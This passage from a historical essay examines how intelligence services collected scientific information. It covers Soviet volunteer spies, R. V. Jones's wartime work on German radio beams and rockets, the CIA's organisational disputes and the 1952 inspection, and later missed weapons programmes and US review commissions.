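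Tolkachev's job therefore determined what he could offer at first, but he then went well beyond it to answer questions from Washington. The questions also increased his danger. In October 1984, because he had requirements to meet, he asked for the return of a camera that the CIA considered too risky.

The American military valued the results highly. In 1979 a senior military reader wrote that Tolkachev was describing new weapon systems in detail that instruments would not provide for many years, if ever. At a seminar that May, military analysts said he had saved them up to five years of research and development. By December the US Air Force had completely changed direction on an electronics package for one of its newest fighters. In 1980 a CIA memorandum described his data on how well Soviet fighter radars resisted jamming as unique, and noted that the government had sought it for years.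 These judgements come from people who benefited from his intelligence, and they are reported in an admiring account in the CIA's own journal. The fighter programme is still strong evidence, because the Air Force committed money based on his information.

The case ended in 1985, when the KGB arrested Tolkachev. News reports at the time said that Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA officer, had betrayed him. The Soviet Union executed Tolkachev in 1986.

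### What two volunteers can prove

The two cases show that one well-placed person can deliver more than a scientific programme might collect in years, and that officers without scientific training can run such a person. They are much weaker evidence about which design a government should choose, because Penkovsky and Tolkachev both volunteered, and the way the CIA was organised did not affect their decisions. A service with a scientific unit could have accepted them just as easily, provided it also had officers who could work in Moscow.

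Any service needs to be able to deal with volunteers, however it organises the rest of its collection. Royden writes that many of the CIA's best agents were volunteers. A specialist programme that could not deal with them would be badly designed, but nobody at the CIA proposed one. The plan that Helms approved in 1962 left the Soviet Russia Division in place and added a group beside it. Penkovsky's success was a good reason not to break up the division or take away its best officers, but it had no bearing on whether ten more officers should spend their time on scientists.

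People also remember the agents who succeeded, and nobody can count the engineers who tried once or twice and went home. In March 1978 Tolkachev wrote that he would give up if he got no reply this time. Had he given up a month earlier, the CIA would have known him only as an unidentified Russian it had sensibly ignored as a possible KGB trick. The two histories also do not show that the CIA was especially ready for the unexpected. In 1960 it had almost nobody in Moscow to receive Penkovsky, and in 1977 headquarters would not allow its capable officers there to answer Tolkachev.

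Volunteers bring what they have, which may not be what analysts most need. In January 1960 the Scientific Intelligence Group's list of objectives included Soviet missiles, nuclear weapons, and biological and chemical warfare. A government that receives many documents about missiles cannot tell from them whether it has missed a biological weapons programme, and may be less likely to notice that it lacks reports on that subject. The government had asked for the jamming data for years without success, so making it a priority had not been enough, but a government that relied on volunteers would also have had to do without the data until Tolkachev chose to come forward.

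The division's doctrine was also to make a concentrated effort to find and recruit Soviet sources, not only wait for volunteers. Neither Penkovsky nor Tolkachev is an example of that effort succeeding. Murphy's scientific unit was a direct attempt at such recruitment. In January 1966, after a little over two years, he reported that its approaches to Soviet scientists had been essentially unproductive, and he proposed to reduce them. Two years is a short trial against a target as difficult as Soviet weapons research. Murphy still decided to keep the unit's headquarters branch so that the division would not lose its knowledge of Soviet science.

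## Scientists as advisers to general collectors

Murphy opposed a scientific unit outside his division, but even he kept a few people at headquarters who understood Soviet science. A government can organize all its scientific collection around such people, with a small group of scientists deciding what to ask, briefing the collectors who already run the sources, and judging what comes back. Britain worked roughly this way during the Second World War, when R. V. Jones was in charge of scientific intelligence for the Air Staff. Bissell tried a version of it at the CIA from 1959 to 1962.

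### What Jones proposed in 1939

In early 1939 a committee on air defence, chaired by the government scientist Henry Tizard, found that British intelligence could not tell it whether Germany was developing radar. The committee wanted a scientist to find out why, but the Treasury refused to pay for one, arguing that British scientists could learn what their foreign colleagues were thinking by talking to them at conferences. The Air Ministry therefore transferred Jones, who was already on its payroll. He had worked on an infrared detector for night fighters, according to the Centre for Scientific Archives (2024), which catalogued his papers. In September 1939 he joined the air section of MI6.

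Jones finished a report on how to organise scientific intelligence on 7 December 1939, and later described it in several ways. In a 1947 lecture, reprinted as the CIA's *Scientific Intelligence*, he said he had asked for "a single scientific intelligence organisation" serving all the armed forces, because many weapons concerned more than one service and Britain was short of scientists. Cummings, in *People, ideas, machines VII*, quotes the report from Jones's memoir. That version proposes a central section with branches attached to the intelligence directors of the navy, army and air force. In a later paper, printed in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Air Intelligence* (1997), Jones recalled proposing a section in each of the three directorates and another in MI6. The three versions are compatible, although the last does not mention a single head.

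Jones's report listed the ways in which secrets get out, including careless talk, deciphered messages, radio transmissions that anyone can hear, and agents placed inside military research departments. Jones thought such agents were valuable but dangerous to place, and that they produced comparatively little. He wrote that a new service should concentrate on accidental indiscretions and on things the enemy could not hide, which Britain's existing codebreakers, interrogators and radio operators could gather. He did not propose a separate corps of scientific spies. The central section would give technical help to espionage but would not take it over.

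Jones wanted more control over collection than an adviser usually has. In British practice, one set of offices gathered information and another fitted it together. He told his 1947 audience that this gave the users of information too little contact with its sources and left nobody responsible for developing new ones. He had done both jobs himself when he worked alone, and he kept them in one section when he acquired a staff. In practice he planned the collection and other organisations carried out most of it, though his own staff occasionally stepped in. In February 1941 one of his officers took a receiver to the south coast and picked up German radar signals that the radio listening service had been missing since the previous July, as Jones recalled in a lecture published by the Royal Air Force Historical Society (1987).

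Tizard and five of the six directors who read the report supported it, but the Admiralty's director of scientific research did not. His deputy, Buckingham, argued that the experts developing British weapons were the best people to judge evidence about German ones, and that one objection was enough to stop the plan. In February 1940 the Admiralty also blocked the appointment of a single assistant, because there was "not enough work" for two people. According to the Royal Air Force Historical Society paper, Jones had no scientific assistant until that November.

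### The Oslo report

Buckingham and Jones had already disagreed over an anonymous report on German technical developments. In the autumn of 1939 the British naval attaché in Oslo received a letter offering the report and asking the British to change the opening words of a German-language news broadcast if they wanted it. The British made the change, and in early November a parcel arrived containing seven pages, with diagrams and an electronic tube. The report described two kinds of German radar, large rockets, rocket-driven glider bombs and an experimental station at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast.

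Many officials, led by Buckingham, thought the Germans had planted the Oslo Report, because they believed no one man could know so much. Jones pointed out that the tube sent with it was more advanced than anything Britain had, so a hoax would have meant giving away very valuable technology. He convinced nobody, and Cummings quotes him recalling that the ministries did not even keep their copies. Jones kept his and consulted it for the rest of the war.

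The Oslo report proved most useful at the end of 1940, when the Germans were preparing a bombing aid called the Y-Apparatus. A bomber flew along a radio beam while a ground station sent it a signal, which the aircraft sent back. From the delay, the ground station worked out how far away the bomber was and when to order it to drop its bombs. The report had described this way of measuring distance, though it did not mention beams, and Jones guessed that the new device would use it. He admitted that one or two lucky guesses had helped. The British had several months' warning and were jamming the Y-Apparatus the first time the Germans relied on it to mark a target.

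The author was Hans Mayer, a German physicist who had written the report on a visit to Oslo. Like Penkovsky and Tolkachev, he volunteered, and no collection plan could have produced him. Whether his information was useful depended on who read it, and scientific knowledge alone was not enough. Buckingham helped to run the Admiralty's research, but Jones made better use of the report because he looked for something he could test and kept the report at hand until other evidence came in.

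### How Jones found the beams

The bombing system that preceded the Y-Apparatus was called Knickebein, or "crooked leg". A transmitter in Germany sent two broad radio beams that overlapped slightly, switching between them so that a pilot heard dots on one side and dashes on the other. The signals merged into a steady tone where the beams overlapped, and the pilot followed this narrow path. A second transmitter, well off to one side, sent another beam across the path near the target so that the crew knew when to bomb.

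In early 1940 Jones had only hints of this. A captured German document referred to a radio navigation system for bombing without sight of the ground, and in March prisoners began to mention Knickebein by name. In June codebreakers at Bletchley Park gave him a short German message suggesting that there was a Knickebein transmitter at Cleves, near the Dutch border, and that someone had detected its beam over England. T. M. Odarenko, who had worked with Jones, writes in his notes to the CIA reprint that the message also showed which bomber formation could use the system. That formation flew only Heinkel 111s, and the British knew what radios a Heinkel carried, so the beams had to be between 28 and 35 megahertz.

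Jones then told the prisoner interrogators what to look for. They soon overheard German airmen telling one another that the British would never find the equipment, which implied that the British already had it in the wreckage of shot-down bombers. Engineers at the Farnborough research establishment had found that the receivers German bombers used for landing in bad visibility were far more sensitive than landing required. Papers from another aircraft, shot down in France, gave the second transmitter's location as Schleswig-Holstein.

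On 21 June Churchill summoned Jones, then aged 28, to a meeting in the Cabinet Room. Jones talked for about twenty minutes and proposed sending up an aircraft to look for the beams. That afternoon Thomas Eckersley, a leading authority on radio waves, said that waves so short could not bend far enough round the earth to reach a bomber over England. His own earlier calculations had suggested they could, but he no longer believed them. A senior signals officer wanted to cancel the flight. Jones replied that Churchill had authorised it and would hear who was responsible if it was cancelled. The aircraft took off that night and found the beams at the expected frequencies. They were consistent with an attack on the Rolls-Royce engine factory at Derby, which Jones had guessed was the most likely target.

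By the time heavy night bombing began, the British had enough jammers to upset the beams, and many bombs meant for London fell in open country. Jones claimed only some of the credit for this. His method had less effect on the next system, the X-Apparatus. His section worked out how it operated and which frequencies to jam, but someone had measured the signal's tone incorrectly, so the jamming was ineffective until almost the end of the year. In November the Germans used the system to bomb Coventry.

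Jones recruited none of the sources who gave him the Knickebein clues. The codebreakers, interrogators and engineers each had a piece that meant little by itself, and the interrogators did better once a scientist had told them what mattered. MI6's agents contributed nothing. The Germans had put up aerials a hundred feet high on turntables three hundred feet across, one of them a few miles from the Netherlands, but no agent reported them. Jones called this a telling failure in his Royal Air Force Historical Society lecture. A scientific adviser can help collectors look in the right place but cannot make up for a lack of agents.

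### Plain questions and difficult answers

In *The Scientific Intelligencer* (1956), Jones wrote that part of the skill was using agents with no scientific training. The scientists had to put their requirements in terms the agents could understand. To find the radar that guided German night fighters, his section first studied the stations on the Channel coast to learn what the equipment looked like. Radio operators then worked out roughly where the fighters were being controlled from, and agents in those areas looked for similar stations. Pilots photographed whatever the agents found.

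Jones once asked a Belgian agent to locate some German searchlights. The agent instead broke into the commander's hut and took a map of every searchlight and radar station across half of Belgium, which required courage but no knowledge of physics.

Judging what collectors brought back took more scientific knowledge. In 1943 British rocket experts estimated that the large German rocket weighed 80 tons and carried a 10-ton warhead, because the only practical rockets they knew burned solid fuel in a heavy steel case. A trial rocket came down in Sweden in June 1944, and engineers who examined the fragments reported a pump that seemed to be lubricated by the fuel it was pumping. Jones recognised this from textbook descriptions of how to liquefy gases, and concluded that one of the fuels was liquid oxygen. He had hundreds of reports on the rocket from agents and prisoners, many of them bogus, and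 he set aside all those that did not mention liquid oxygen. The five that were left all gave low weights. He estimated that the rocket weighed 12 tons and carried a 1-ton warhead, which was about right.

Jones used the case to argue that the home expert should be a source and not the judge, since an expert who has failed to make something work tends to conclude that it is impossible. The strongest evidence against this is his own mistake about the flying bomb. He deduced from the layout of the fuel stores that its engine burned hydrogen peroxide, when only the launching catapult used it. The nerve gases, which he considered probably Britain's worst failure to detect a new German weapon, support his argument. Chemical warfare experts at Porton Down, not the intelligence staff, had assessed those reports, though this explanation is a convenient one for Jones to give.

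### How far to trust Jones's account

Most of this comes from Jones. In his University of Exeter doctoral thesis, *R. V. Jones and the Birth of Scientific Intelligence*, Goodchild (2013) argues that the history of the subject has relied almost entirely on Jones's memories. He compared Jones's accounts of the beams, the radio war and the German missiles with documents from the time, and concluded that far more people and organisations took part than Jones's readers would suppose.

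Jones's writings give some reason for caution. According to Cummings, Jones learned in 1953 who had written the Oslo report and agreed to keep the name secret. Yet in his 1956 article he wrote as if the British had never identified the author. He was honourably protecting a source, but readers could not have known that the account was incomplete.

Some of Jones's account has independent support. The official minute refusing him an assistant survives in the public records, and Churchill described the June meeting in his own memoirs. Goodchild's criticism bears more on who deserves the credit than on whether the beams existed. It also affects any lesson about how large an intelligence section should be. Jones believed in employing as few people as possible, each as able as possible, and his section stayed small. But the historian Sebastian Cox, speaking at the same Royal Air Force Historical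 Society symposium, said that air intelligence as a whole grew from about 40 officers in 1939 to over 700 by the end of the war. Jones's few scientists depended on these people and on the codebreakers, and he thanked thousands of sources.

The arrangement ended soon after the war. Jones left in 1946 for a professorship at Aberdeen. The Centre for Scientific Archives records that he left over the proposed post-war organisation, and that a return in 1952–53 was unsatisfactory. According to Cummings's summary of the memoir, committees replaced individual responsibility, and the government moved analysts away from the collectors. Jones thought that scientific intelligence needed one head who could settle a dispute between an expert and an agent's report, and that a committee of the services would probably give the experts back their veto. This is Jones's side of the dispute, and a peacetime government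 had reasons to spread the responsibility, including the risk that nobody could correct a single head who was wrong.

### Bissell's version

Bissell wanted scientific knowledge spread through the Clandestine Service. According to the CIA history, he was willing to pay scientists more but opposed giving them a separate career. He also thought the service was "fat at home, lean abroad", so he cut the scientific branch at headquarters and tried to reserve its vacancies for able people with scientific training. Few such people were available. The branch had created a section for missiles and space but could not find anyone qualified to staff it, even with personal help from the CIA's director of personnel, and gave up in mid-1959.

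In his memorandum of January 1961, Bissell put operating skill ahead of scientific training, but he argued that some scientific background would make a case officer better at the job and more interested in it. He wanted analysts and case officers to deal with each other directly, without "unnecessary brokerage". The Scientific Intelligence Group would help when something went wrong but would not act as an intermediary. In less sensitive cases, he thought officers could relax the rule against discussing sources if that would help an analyst to help them.

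This was a sensible answer to a real complaint, but others were free to ignore most of the Group's work. Jones's section, by contrast, had framed the questions and judged the answers itself.

#### Why the exchange of officers failed

In 1959 the Inspector General recommended that the scientific branch and the Office of Scientific Intelligence exchange officers. Neither office liked the idea. Bissell formally advised the Director to reject it, but he kept arguing for some form of exchange. The branch objected that scientists on temporary loan would delay building a permanent corps. Bissell replied that the CIA could recruit and exchange people at the same time.

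In practice neither office would spare its people, because the branch already had empty posts and the analysts' office wanted qualified replacements first. The Soviet Russia Division doubted that analysts could work in operations. By the end of 1960 one analyst had moved permanently to the Group, the Far East Division had taken another as a scientific counsellor, and the Soviet Russia Division had lent one officer to the analysts. Every office that took part would lose a scarce person at once, while the benefit would come later and might go to somebody else. Bissell could have ordered the transfers or found replacements, but he did neither. Jones had not needed an exchange, because he worked inside MI6 and for the Air Staff at the same time.

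#### Why the divisions could ignore the programme

By 1960 the Group had learned that commenting on each division's draft plans changed very little, so it drafted the Scientific Operations Program of 1961 for the whole service. Bissell approved the programme with small reservations about the deployment of officers. He told the Group to "actively pursue this matter" with the divisions, and wanted them to know that he hoped they would redirect their people.

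The divisions suspected that the staff wanted to take over assigning officers and planning operations, two powers they guarded closely. They did not have to give up either. The Western Europe Division reported more scientific case officers than the Group had counted, but it included part-timers. The Near East Division left out its estimate of the time its officers spent on science. The Eastern Europe Division listed what it was doing and avoided promising to do more. Most of the programme's targets were Soviet, but the Soviet Russia Division, which controlled planning against them, assigned no officers to science full time.

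The Far East Division did respond, and later asked the Group to help it set up a scientific section for its China operations. Advice could therefore work where a division already wanted it. The divisions also accepted many of the programme's collection objectives, but they resisted its proposals about people, which Bissell cared about most. Late in 1961 Murphy, then acting chief of the Eastern Europe Division, told the history's author that no such programme existed or could exist, whatever was written in the papers. The author had worked on the programme and calls it "defective and ambiguous", because it left the divisions' power of command untouched. The Group continued its surveys until mid-1962 but drafted no more programmes for the whole service.

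### What the British had that the CIA lacked

War gave Jones sources that the CIA did not have. Every bomber shot down over England brought equipment, documents and sometimes prisoners, while the CIA was trying to learn about Soviet laboratories in peacetime. Jones could also test his predictions quickly. Aircrew could search for a beam the same night, but a case officer who started cultivating a missile engineer in 1961 might have nothing to report for years. War did not make officials listen to Jones, however, and the Admiralty refused him an assistant five months after the war began.

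A small staff explains little, because the Scientific Intelligence Group was small too. Ability may have mattered more, but that is hard to judge because Jones himself is the main source on his ability.

Jones and the CIA's scientific analysts differed much more clearly in their access to sources, which matters because advisers have trouble identifying gaps in the best evidence if they cannot see it. Jones read decoded messages, briefed interrogators and asked pilots for particular photographs, so he could compare a prisoner's remark with a radio receiver on a workbench. The CIA's analysts worked from written reports, and even the Group's supporters inside the Clandestine Service did not know the full details of the Penkovsky case.

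Jones also had a superior who would act. He had Churchill's backing, and Charles Portal, the head of the air force, invited him to get in touch directly if normal channels failed. Scoville's powerful listeners, including the CIA's director and the chairman of the President's intelligence advisory board, responded with inquiries and recommendations. Jones's request was far easier to grant, because he wanted one aircraft for one night, while Scoville wanted dozens of careers redirected for years. Even so, Bissell agreed with his advisers about the priority but did not give the orders.

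An advisory group therefore needs to see what the collectors bring in, and needs someone above the collectors who will turn its advice into orders. The British had both for most of the war, but the CIA's Group had less of both, and by early 1962 its leaders had decided to ask for their own operating authority.

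## How much scientific intelligence goes uncollected

The Scientific Intelligence Group asked for its own officers because its leaders believed that the CIA was missing scientific information it could have had. This is under-collection, which means gathering less on a subject than its agreed priority and the available access would justify. The definition includes access because a service that knows little about a laboratory nobody could have entered has not under-collected on it. Nobody can count the reports that collectors never wrote, so both sides in the dispute relied on indirect evidence.

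### Three ways to measure a gap

One way to estimate how much goes uncollected is to work out what share of requirements collectors answered. The result depends on what counts as an answer and on how analysts write the requirements, since a long guide to Soviet missiles might count as one requirement or as forty. Weber reports that the Office of Scientific Intelligence had to check whether collectors had responded to its requirements or had only sent low-grade information. The office also cancelled outdated requirements, which was sensible but would raise the share answered even if collectors learned nothing new. A more serious weakness is that analysts mostly ask about programmes they have heard of, so a service could answer every requirement and still know nothing about a weapon that no analyst had thought of.

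Another way to estimate how much goes uncollected is to compare effort with priority, as Bissell did in January 1961 when he guessed that science was getting too few hours. This works best at the extremes. If a subject is near the top of the priority list and no officer is working on it, something has probably gone wrong. In other cases, the count of hours depends on how officers label their time, since a source like Penkovsky reports on several subjects at once. A high priority also doesn't justify many hours if nobody can get access.

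The most convincing evidence comes after a war, a defection or an inspection, when a government can compare what the other side had with what its own files recorded. But investigators tend to study the surprises that did harm, and they cannot count programmes that are still secret. Finding a hidden laboratory also does not prove that a better-organised service would have found it sooner.

In the CIA's early years, even a rough assessment of how much went uncollected was difficult because the scientific reports reaching Washington were too poorly organised for analysts to easily see what was missing. Weber writes that scientific intelligence had a reputation as the weakest kind of intelligence that government leaders received.

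### Four reasons for missing something

An intelligence service can miss a fact about a new missile because nobody asked about it, nobody had access to it, nobody recognised its importance, or someone lost it on the way to the analyst. Each cause needs a different remedy.

| Cause | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked | No requirement mentions the laboratory that is designing the missile | Analysts who follow the science closely enough to ask new questions |
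| Nobody had access | Every engineer on the project lives in a closed city | Recruitment, instruments or a volunteer |
| Nobody recognised it | An engineer mentions a new fuel, and the case officer leaves it out of the report | Training, or collectors who know the subject |
| Someone lost it on the way | The case officer reports the fuel, but a summary omits it | Direct contact between collectors and analysts |

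Scientifically trained collectors help most with recognition and may also improve access to other scientists. They can do little about a report that sits in a Washington office for a month.

Weber blames the shortage of good scientific information on two of these causes. Many of the most important targets in the Soviet Union and China were inaccessible, and many collectors had neither the interest nor the competence to pursue them. Weber ran the office that wanted the information, but the CIA's own inspectors had found all four causes in 1952.

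### The inspection of 1952

In February 1952, three years after the CIA set up its scientific office, inspectors finished a survey of the office's performance. The CIA's *OSI Survey Report* (1952) identified two major problems. The primary deficiency, it found, was "a failure in the collection of significant raw intelligence". The other problem was the office's quarrel with the armed services over who should study what.

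The inspectors found "abysmal gaps" in American knowledge of Soviet research and gave three reasons: laboratories in a police state were hard to penetrate, results became weaker the further the analyst was from the collector, and the CIA was making poor use of material already available. Much of this "failure in collection" therefore concerned information that some part of the American government already had or could have bought.

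Soviet scientific journals were the clearest example. The inspectors considered open literature the most prolific source on Soviet science, yet they found that the CIA was neglecting it. They blamed this partly on a shortage of staff, but more on a failure to confront the problem. Another copy of the survey, which the CIA released with different deletions, identifies the unit responsible as FDD, the Foreign Documents Division. The division produced regular abstracts, which analysts read before deciding what to have translated in full. The people writing the abstracts were not scientists, and they too often missed a significant point and unintentionally disguised it, so the analyst had no reason to order the translation. The inspectors thought it would be better for the unit to list each journal's contents and let the analysts choose.

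Sending questions to the field caused much the same problems as getting information back. An analyst first had to clear a requirement for secret collection with other interested agencies, and then a technical staff in the CIA's covert-action office repeated the process. Non-scientists reworded the requirement along the way, and the inspectors found that they tended to change its meaning or emphasis. A question about how a Soviet chemist purified a compound could become a question about what the compound was for. Secret collection worked best where the analyst dealt directly with the person managing it in the field. The inspectors therefore recommended the closest contact that security would allow, and Bissell was still asking for much the same thing nine years later.

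Some requirements got no response at all. Collectors had told the inspectors that they wanted more specific requirements. The inspectors wrote that it was "something of a shock" to hear from analysts that collectors had ignored such requirements for months. At the inspectors' request, collectors were to start reporting regularly on whether they were still seeking the information and whether they could get it.

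The reports that did arrive were late. The inspectors checked a few cases, too few for a reliable average, and found that raw material took an average of 12 to 15 days to reach the analyst after the CIA's Office of Collection and Dissemination received it. It had taken even longer to get there from the collecting office, so the whole journey probably took about a month. Such a delay matters little for a report on a five-year research plan, but it can prevent an analyst from putting a follow-up question to a traveller who is about to go home.

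Rules and rivalries caused further losses:

- The Armed Forces Security Agency, which intercepted foreign communications, would not let the scientific analysts use its material until it had translated and published it, so that every customer had the same chance. The inspectors wanted language experts to work directly on the raw material.
- Air Force intelligence objected to the analysts seeing photographs of what might have been missile launching ramps in eastern Asia. The analysts saw the pictures but were still waiting for the negatives eight weeks after asking for them.
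- The CIA's secret collectors sometimes gave reports to the armed services on condition that the services did not pass them back to the CIA's own scientific office.

The inspectors also described a proposal to test the blood of Korean War prisoners and map which diseases people in different parts of China could resist. They thought the results might be valuable for biological warfare. The project had made no progress, partly because the agencies kept intelligence and operations apart. The inspectors counted this as a loss, but there were good moral reasons not to use prisoners this way, and those reasons would have applied even if the agencies had given the project high priority.

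Much of this came from analysts describing their own frustrations, so the survey probably understates the collectors' side. The inspectors also judged the analysts more favorably than Weber does. They praised the careful evaluations that analysts wrote for collectors, whereas Weber says the office's collection staff later had to bring about a healthier attitude to that work. Still, the analysts had no obvious reason to invent the abstracts or the repeated clearances, and the inspectors checked some of the delays themselves.

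The survey supports the specialists on one important point, because the inspectors agreed that the average collector did not know enough to recognise a significant scientific fact. But most of the faults they described were in Washington. Scientists reading journals, and analysts who could telephone the right desk officer, would have fixed more of these faults than a corps of scientific spies.

### What the CIA found between 1960 and 1962

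The next attempt to measure the problem, in the summer of 1959, focused on effort. The Scientific Operations Branch, soon to become the Scientific Intelligence Group, asked each area division for its scientific objectives, the guidance it was using, the operations it had under way or in preparation, and the number of people assigned to scientific work at headquarters and abroad. The CIA history records confusion from the start about how to count those people. It partly attributes the lack of scientific plans to the divisions being used to planning for economic and political information but not for science. That cannot have been true of every division, because the Soviet Russia Division said it made no separate plans for economic intelligence either.

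The group's chief gave Bissell the results at the beginning of October 1960. He reported that:

- the divisions had no proper programmes for scientific collection
- too few case officers specialised in it
- headquarters relied too much on officers abroad to take the initiative
- the written directives that set each station's tasks were inadequate
- senior managers still paid too little attention to the need for a special effort.

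The history calls this factual confirmation of some of the charges from Scoville's office. The findings confirm that the divisions were not organised as the group thought they should be but, as the history summarises them, do not identify a Soviet weapon the CIA had missed or a willing source it had failed to use. The group also had an interest in the result, since it wanted more central direction and would have provided that direction itself.

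Bissell's admission three months later was not an independent check on these findings, because his view, which he called a "suspicion", came partly from the group's report and Scoville's complaints.

The White House inquiry led to a request for figures. On 30 October 1961 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, sent the CIA the advisory board's recommendation for an early assessment of intelligence on Soviet science and technology. The acting director, General Charles Cabell, gave General Balmer until 15 December. Balmer's staff asked the Foreign Intelligence Staff what proportion of its collection effort went to science.

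The staff's chief, Lloyd George, told Bissell that he was worried about the question because Balmer's team was counting only agent operations. Leaving out intercepted signals and aerial photography might make the service look more neglectful than it was. This was a fair objection to a total, since a service needs fewer agents to work on a question it has already answered with photographs. The objection was weaker against Balmer's eventual finding of a gap in Soviet weapons research and design, where he thought instruments were unlikely to help much.

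Part-time work on science in agent operations had grown while full-time work had shrunk, so counting everyone involved would have shown an improvement, but counting only specialists would have shown a decline. The Foreign Intelligence Staff preferred to count only specialists and judged that the effort was "still substantially below" what the agreed requirements demanded. This judgment depended on the staff's own estimate of how much would be enough.

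Balmer's report reached the United States Intelligence Board on 21 May 1962, five months late. In August he asked every agency to estimate the people and money it would need to carry out his recommendations, and the CIA's director assigned Scoville to coordinate the replies. Helms told Scoville that the Clandestine Service had a plan, but he sent the numbers to the deputy director instead, explaining that he did not want the service's resources "discussed or debated" in the board.

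The CIA has censored nearly all the staffing figures in the released history, so the public cannot check the numbers. The history shows that full-time scientific work declined in 1961, but not whether the number of officers fell from, say, 40 to 30 or from 4 to 3.

### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why specialists thought a small unit could make a large difference. No agency is known to have measured the real numbers.

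Suppose generalist officers come across 1,000 useful scientific items in a year. They notice 30% of them, recognise the importance of 50% of those, and pass on 70% of what they recognise with the meaning intact. Analysts receive 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 105 items. A specialist unit that manages 90% at each step passes on 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, of what it comes across, so it needs to come across only about 144 items (105 ÷ 0.729) to match the generalist officers.

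Losses compound from step to step, so a service gains most by improving its weakest step. The table shows what happens if the general officers reach 90% at one step and stay the same at the others.

| Change | Items that reach analysts |
|---|---|
| None | 105 |
| Pass on 90% instead of 70% | 135 |
| Recognise 90% instead of 50% | 189 |
| Notice 90% instead of 30% | 315 |

The service could also get 315 items by improving every step moderately, so that officers noticed half of the items, recognised 70% of those and passed on 90% of the ones they recognised. That would triple the original total without a specialist unit.

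The unit's advantage also depends on its success rate at each step. If it succeeded 60% of the time at each one, it would pass on only 21.6% of the items it met, and it would need to meet about 486 to match the general officers. If it sent its reports through the slow offices that the inspectors described in 1952, its success rate at the last step would fall, no matter how well its officers understood physics.

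Access also limits what a unit can deliver. Five officers who came across only 50 useful items in a year could deliver about 36 at their original rate of 72.9%. The calculation treats all items as equal, although Tolkachev's first 91 pages were worth more than hundreds of remarks overheard at conferences. The numbers show that a specialist unit can be much smaller than the force it competes with, but whether it would do better in practice depends on percentages that nobody knows.

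### Two programmes that stayed hidden

Later discoveries show more clearly what intelligence services can miss. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its work on biological weapons. Much of the new research took place in the institutes of Biopreparat, which appeared to develop civilian medicines and vaccines. Western governments did have suspicions. In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological laboratory, and the United States asked the Soviet Union to explain it. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible.

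Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 while on a trip to France. He described a programme much larger and more advanced than Western governments had believed. Western intelligence had therefore missed its scale for about fifteen years.

The most obvious cause was lack of access. The programme was secret even from most Soviet officials, and its buildings could pass for ordinary pharmaceutical plants, so photographs revealed little about their purpose. Difficulty recognising weapons research may also have contributed, because it uses much of the same equipment as legitimate vaccine research. A microbiologist among the officers watching Soviet science might have asked more about Biopreparat and might even have met Pasechnik on one of his trips. But there is no way to know whether Pasechnik would have talked then, since he,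 like Penkovsky and Tolkachev, chose for himself when to come forward.

Iraq is a better example of a failure of recognition. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly began trying to enrich uranium. Western analysts looked mainly for gas centrifuges, the modern method, and Iraq was trying to build them. After the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors discovered that it had also put great effort into calutrons, which use very large electromagnets to separate uranium isotopes. American scientists had used calutrons to make material for the Hiroshima bomb, then largely abandoned them because they used so much electricity.

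Few experts expected anyone to revive the use of calutrons to enrich uranium. R. V. Jones had warned of a similar mistake, in which specialists assume that an enemy will not do what they themselves have rejected. Scientific training could therefore have made the error either more or less likely. The officers best able to spot calutrons would have known the history of the Manhattan Project and had an open mind about what a government with plenty of oil and electricity might be willing to build. Access was also a problem, and the discovery depended heavily on an Iraqi defector and on inspectors who could enter the sites after Iraq's defeat.

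Both cases show that a major weapons programme can stay largely hidden from several capable services at once. The services already knew that Soviet biology and Iraqi nuclear research mattered, so giving those subjects a higher priority would probably not have been enough.

### What later reviews found

American reviews since 2000 have continued to report weak scientific collection, although the most detailed evidence is classified. The most important is the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), which examined intelligence on weapons of mass destruction after the invasion of Iraq. The presidential commission interviewed hundreds of experts and read thousands of documents.

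*The Changing Proliferation Threat and the Intelligence Response*, the chapter on biological weapons, reports that a senior official in the CIA's Counterproliferation Division told the commission that the agencies knew no more about the threat than they had five years earlier, and would know even less in another five. The commission found that the agencies' analysis often relied on unsupported assumptions, but it considered their failure to collect intelligence a worse problem. Traditional collection methods did not work well against small biological programmes, and the agencies were badly set up to follow the large amount of relevant information already available, much of it public.

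The commission gave the example of al-Qaeda's ambitious biological work in Afghanistan, which the agencies had not known about before the war there. It concluded that they could have learned a lot about this work from public or government sources. The details are in the classified version of its report, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the clues were. If the commission was right, the main problem was that nobody had brought the available facts together, as with the Soviet journals in 1952.

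Experts were also scarce. An analyst studying a foreign nuclear programme could consult thousands of Americans who worked in their own country's programme, but the United States had ended its offensive biological programme 35 years earlier and had no working weapons biologists to ask. The commission recommended a group of scientific advisers, fellowships for young biologists, and a single strategy for choosing biological targets, with a senior official who would work on nothing else. This was close to Scoville's idea of a central programme that assigned tasks. The commission also wanted specific new efforts to collect intelligence on the targets the strategy identified, but its published recommendations did not call for a separate corps of biologist spies.

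A second commission, chaired by Maurice Sonnenberg and Samantha Ravich, reviewed the research that intelligence agencies pay for. Its *Report of the National Commission* (2013) found that the agencies made only a "limited effort" to understand what rival countries were trying to achieve through research, especially outside the military. The national intelligence manager for science and technology paid too little attention to private companies, which were making many of the advances.

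The evidence in the public version is thin. To show that important work was happening abroad, the commission cited a Czech method of weaving nanofibres, Chinese measurements of subatomic particles, and the search for the Higgs boson at CERN, the European physics laboratory. All three were public knowledge, and the commission's footnotes cite public websites. These examples show that good science was spreading abroad, but not that American intelligence had missed any of it. The commission was mainly concerned with the agencies' research budgets, and better knowledge of foreign science was one of its arguments for managing them differently.

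The central finding of the Democratic-led House Intelligence Committee's *The China Deep Dive* (2020) was that American intelligence "has not sufficiently adapted to a changing geopolitical and technological environment", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *House intelligence panel report* (2020). That finding covers global health, economic security and climate change as well as technology, so it is not about scientific collection alone.

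The House Intelligence Committee examined collection in detail. According to its *China Deep Dive Fact Sheet* (2020), staff reviewed thousands of assessments, spent hundreds of hours with intelligence officers and visited more than a dozen organisations. They judged each agency at every stage from planning to evaluation. The chapters containing those judgements are secret, and only the summary is public.

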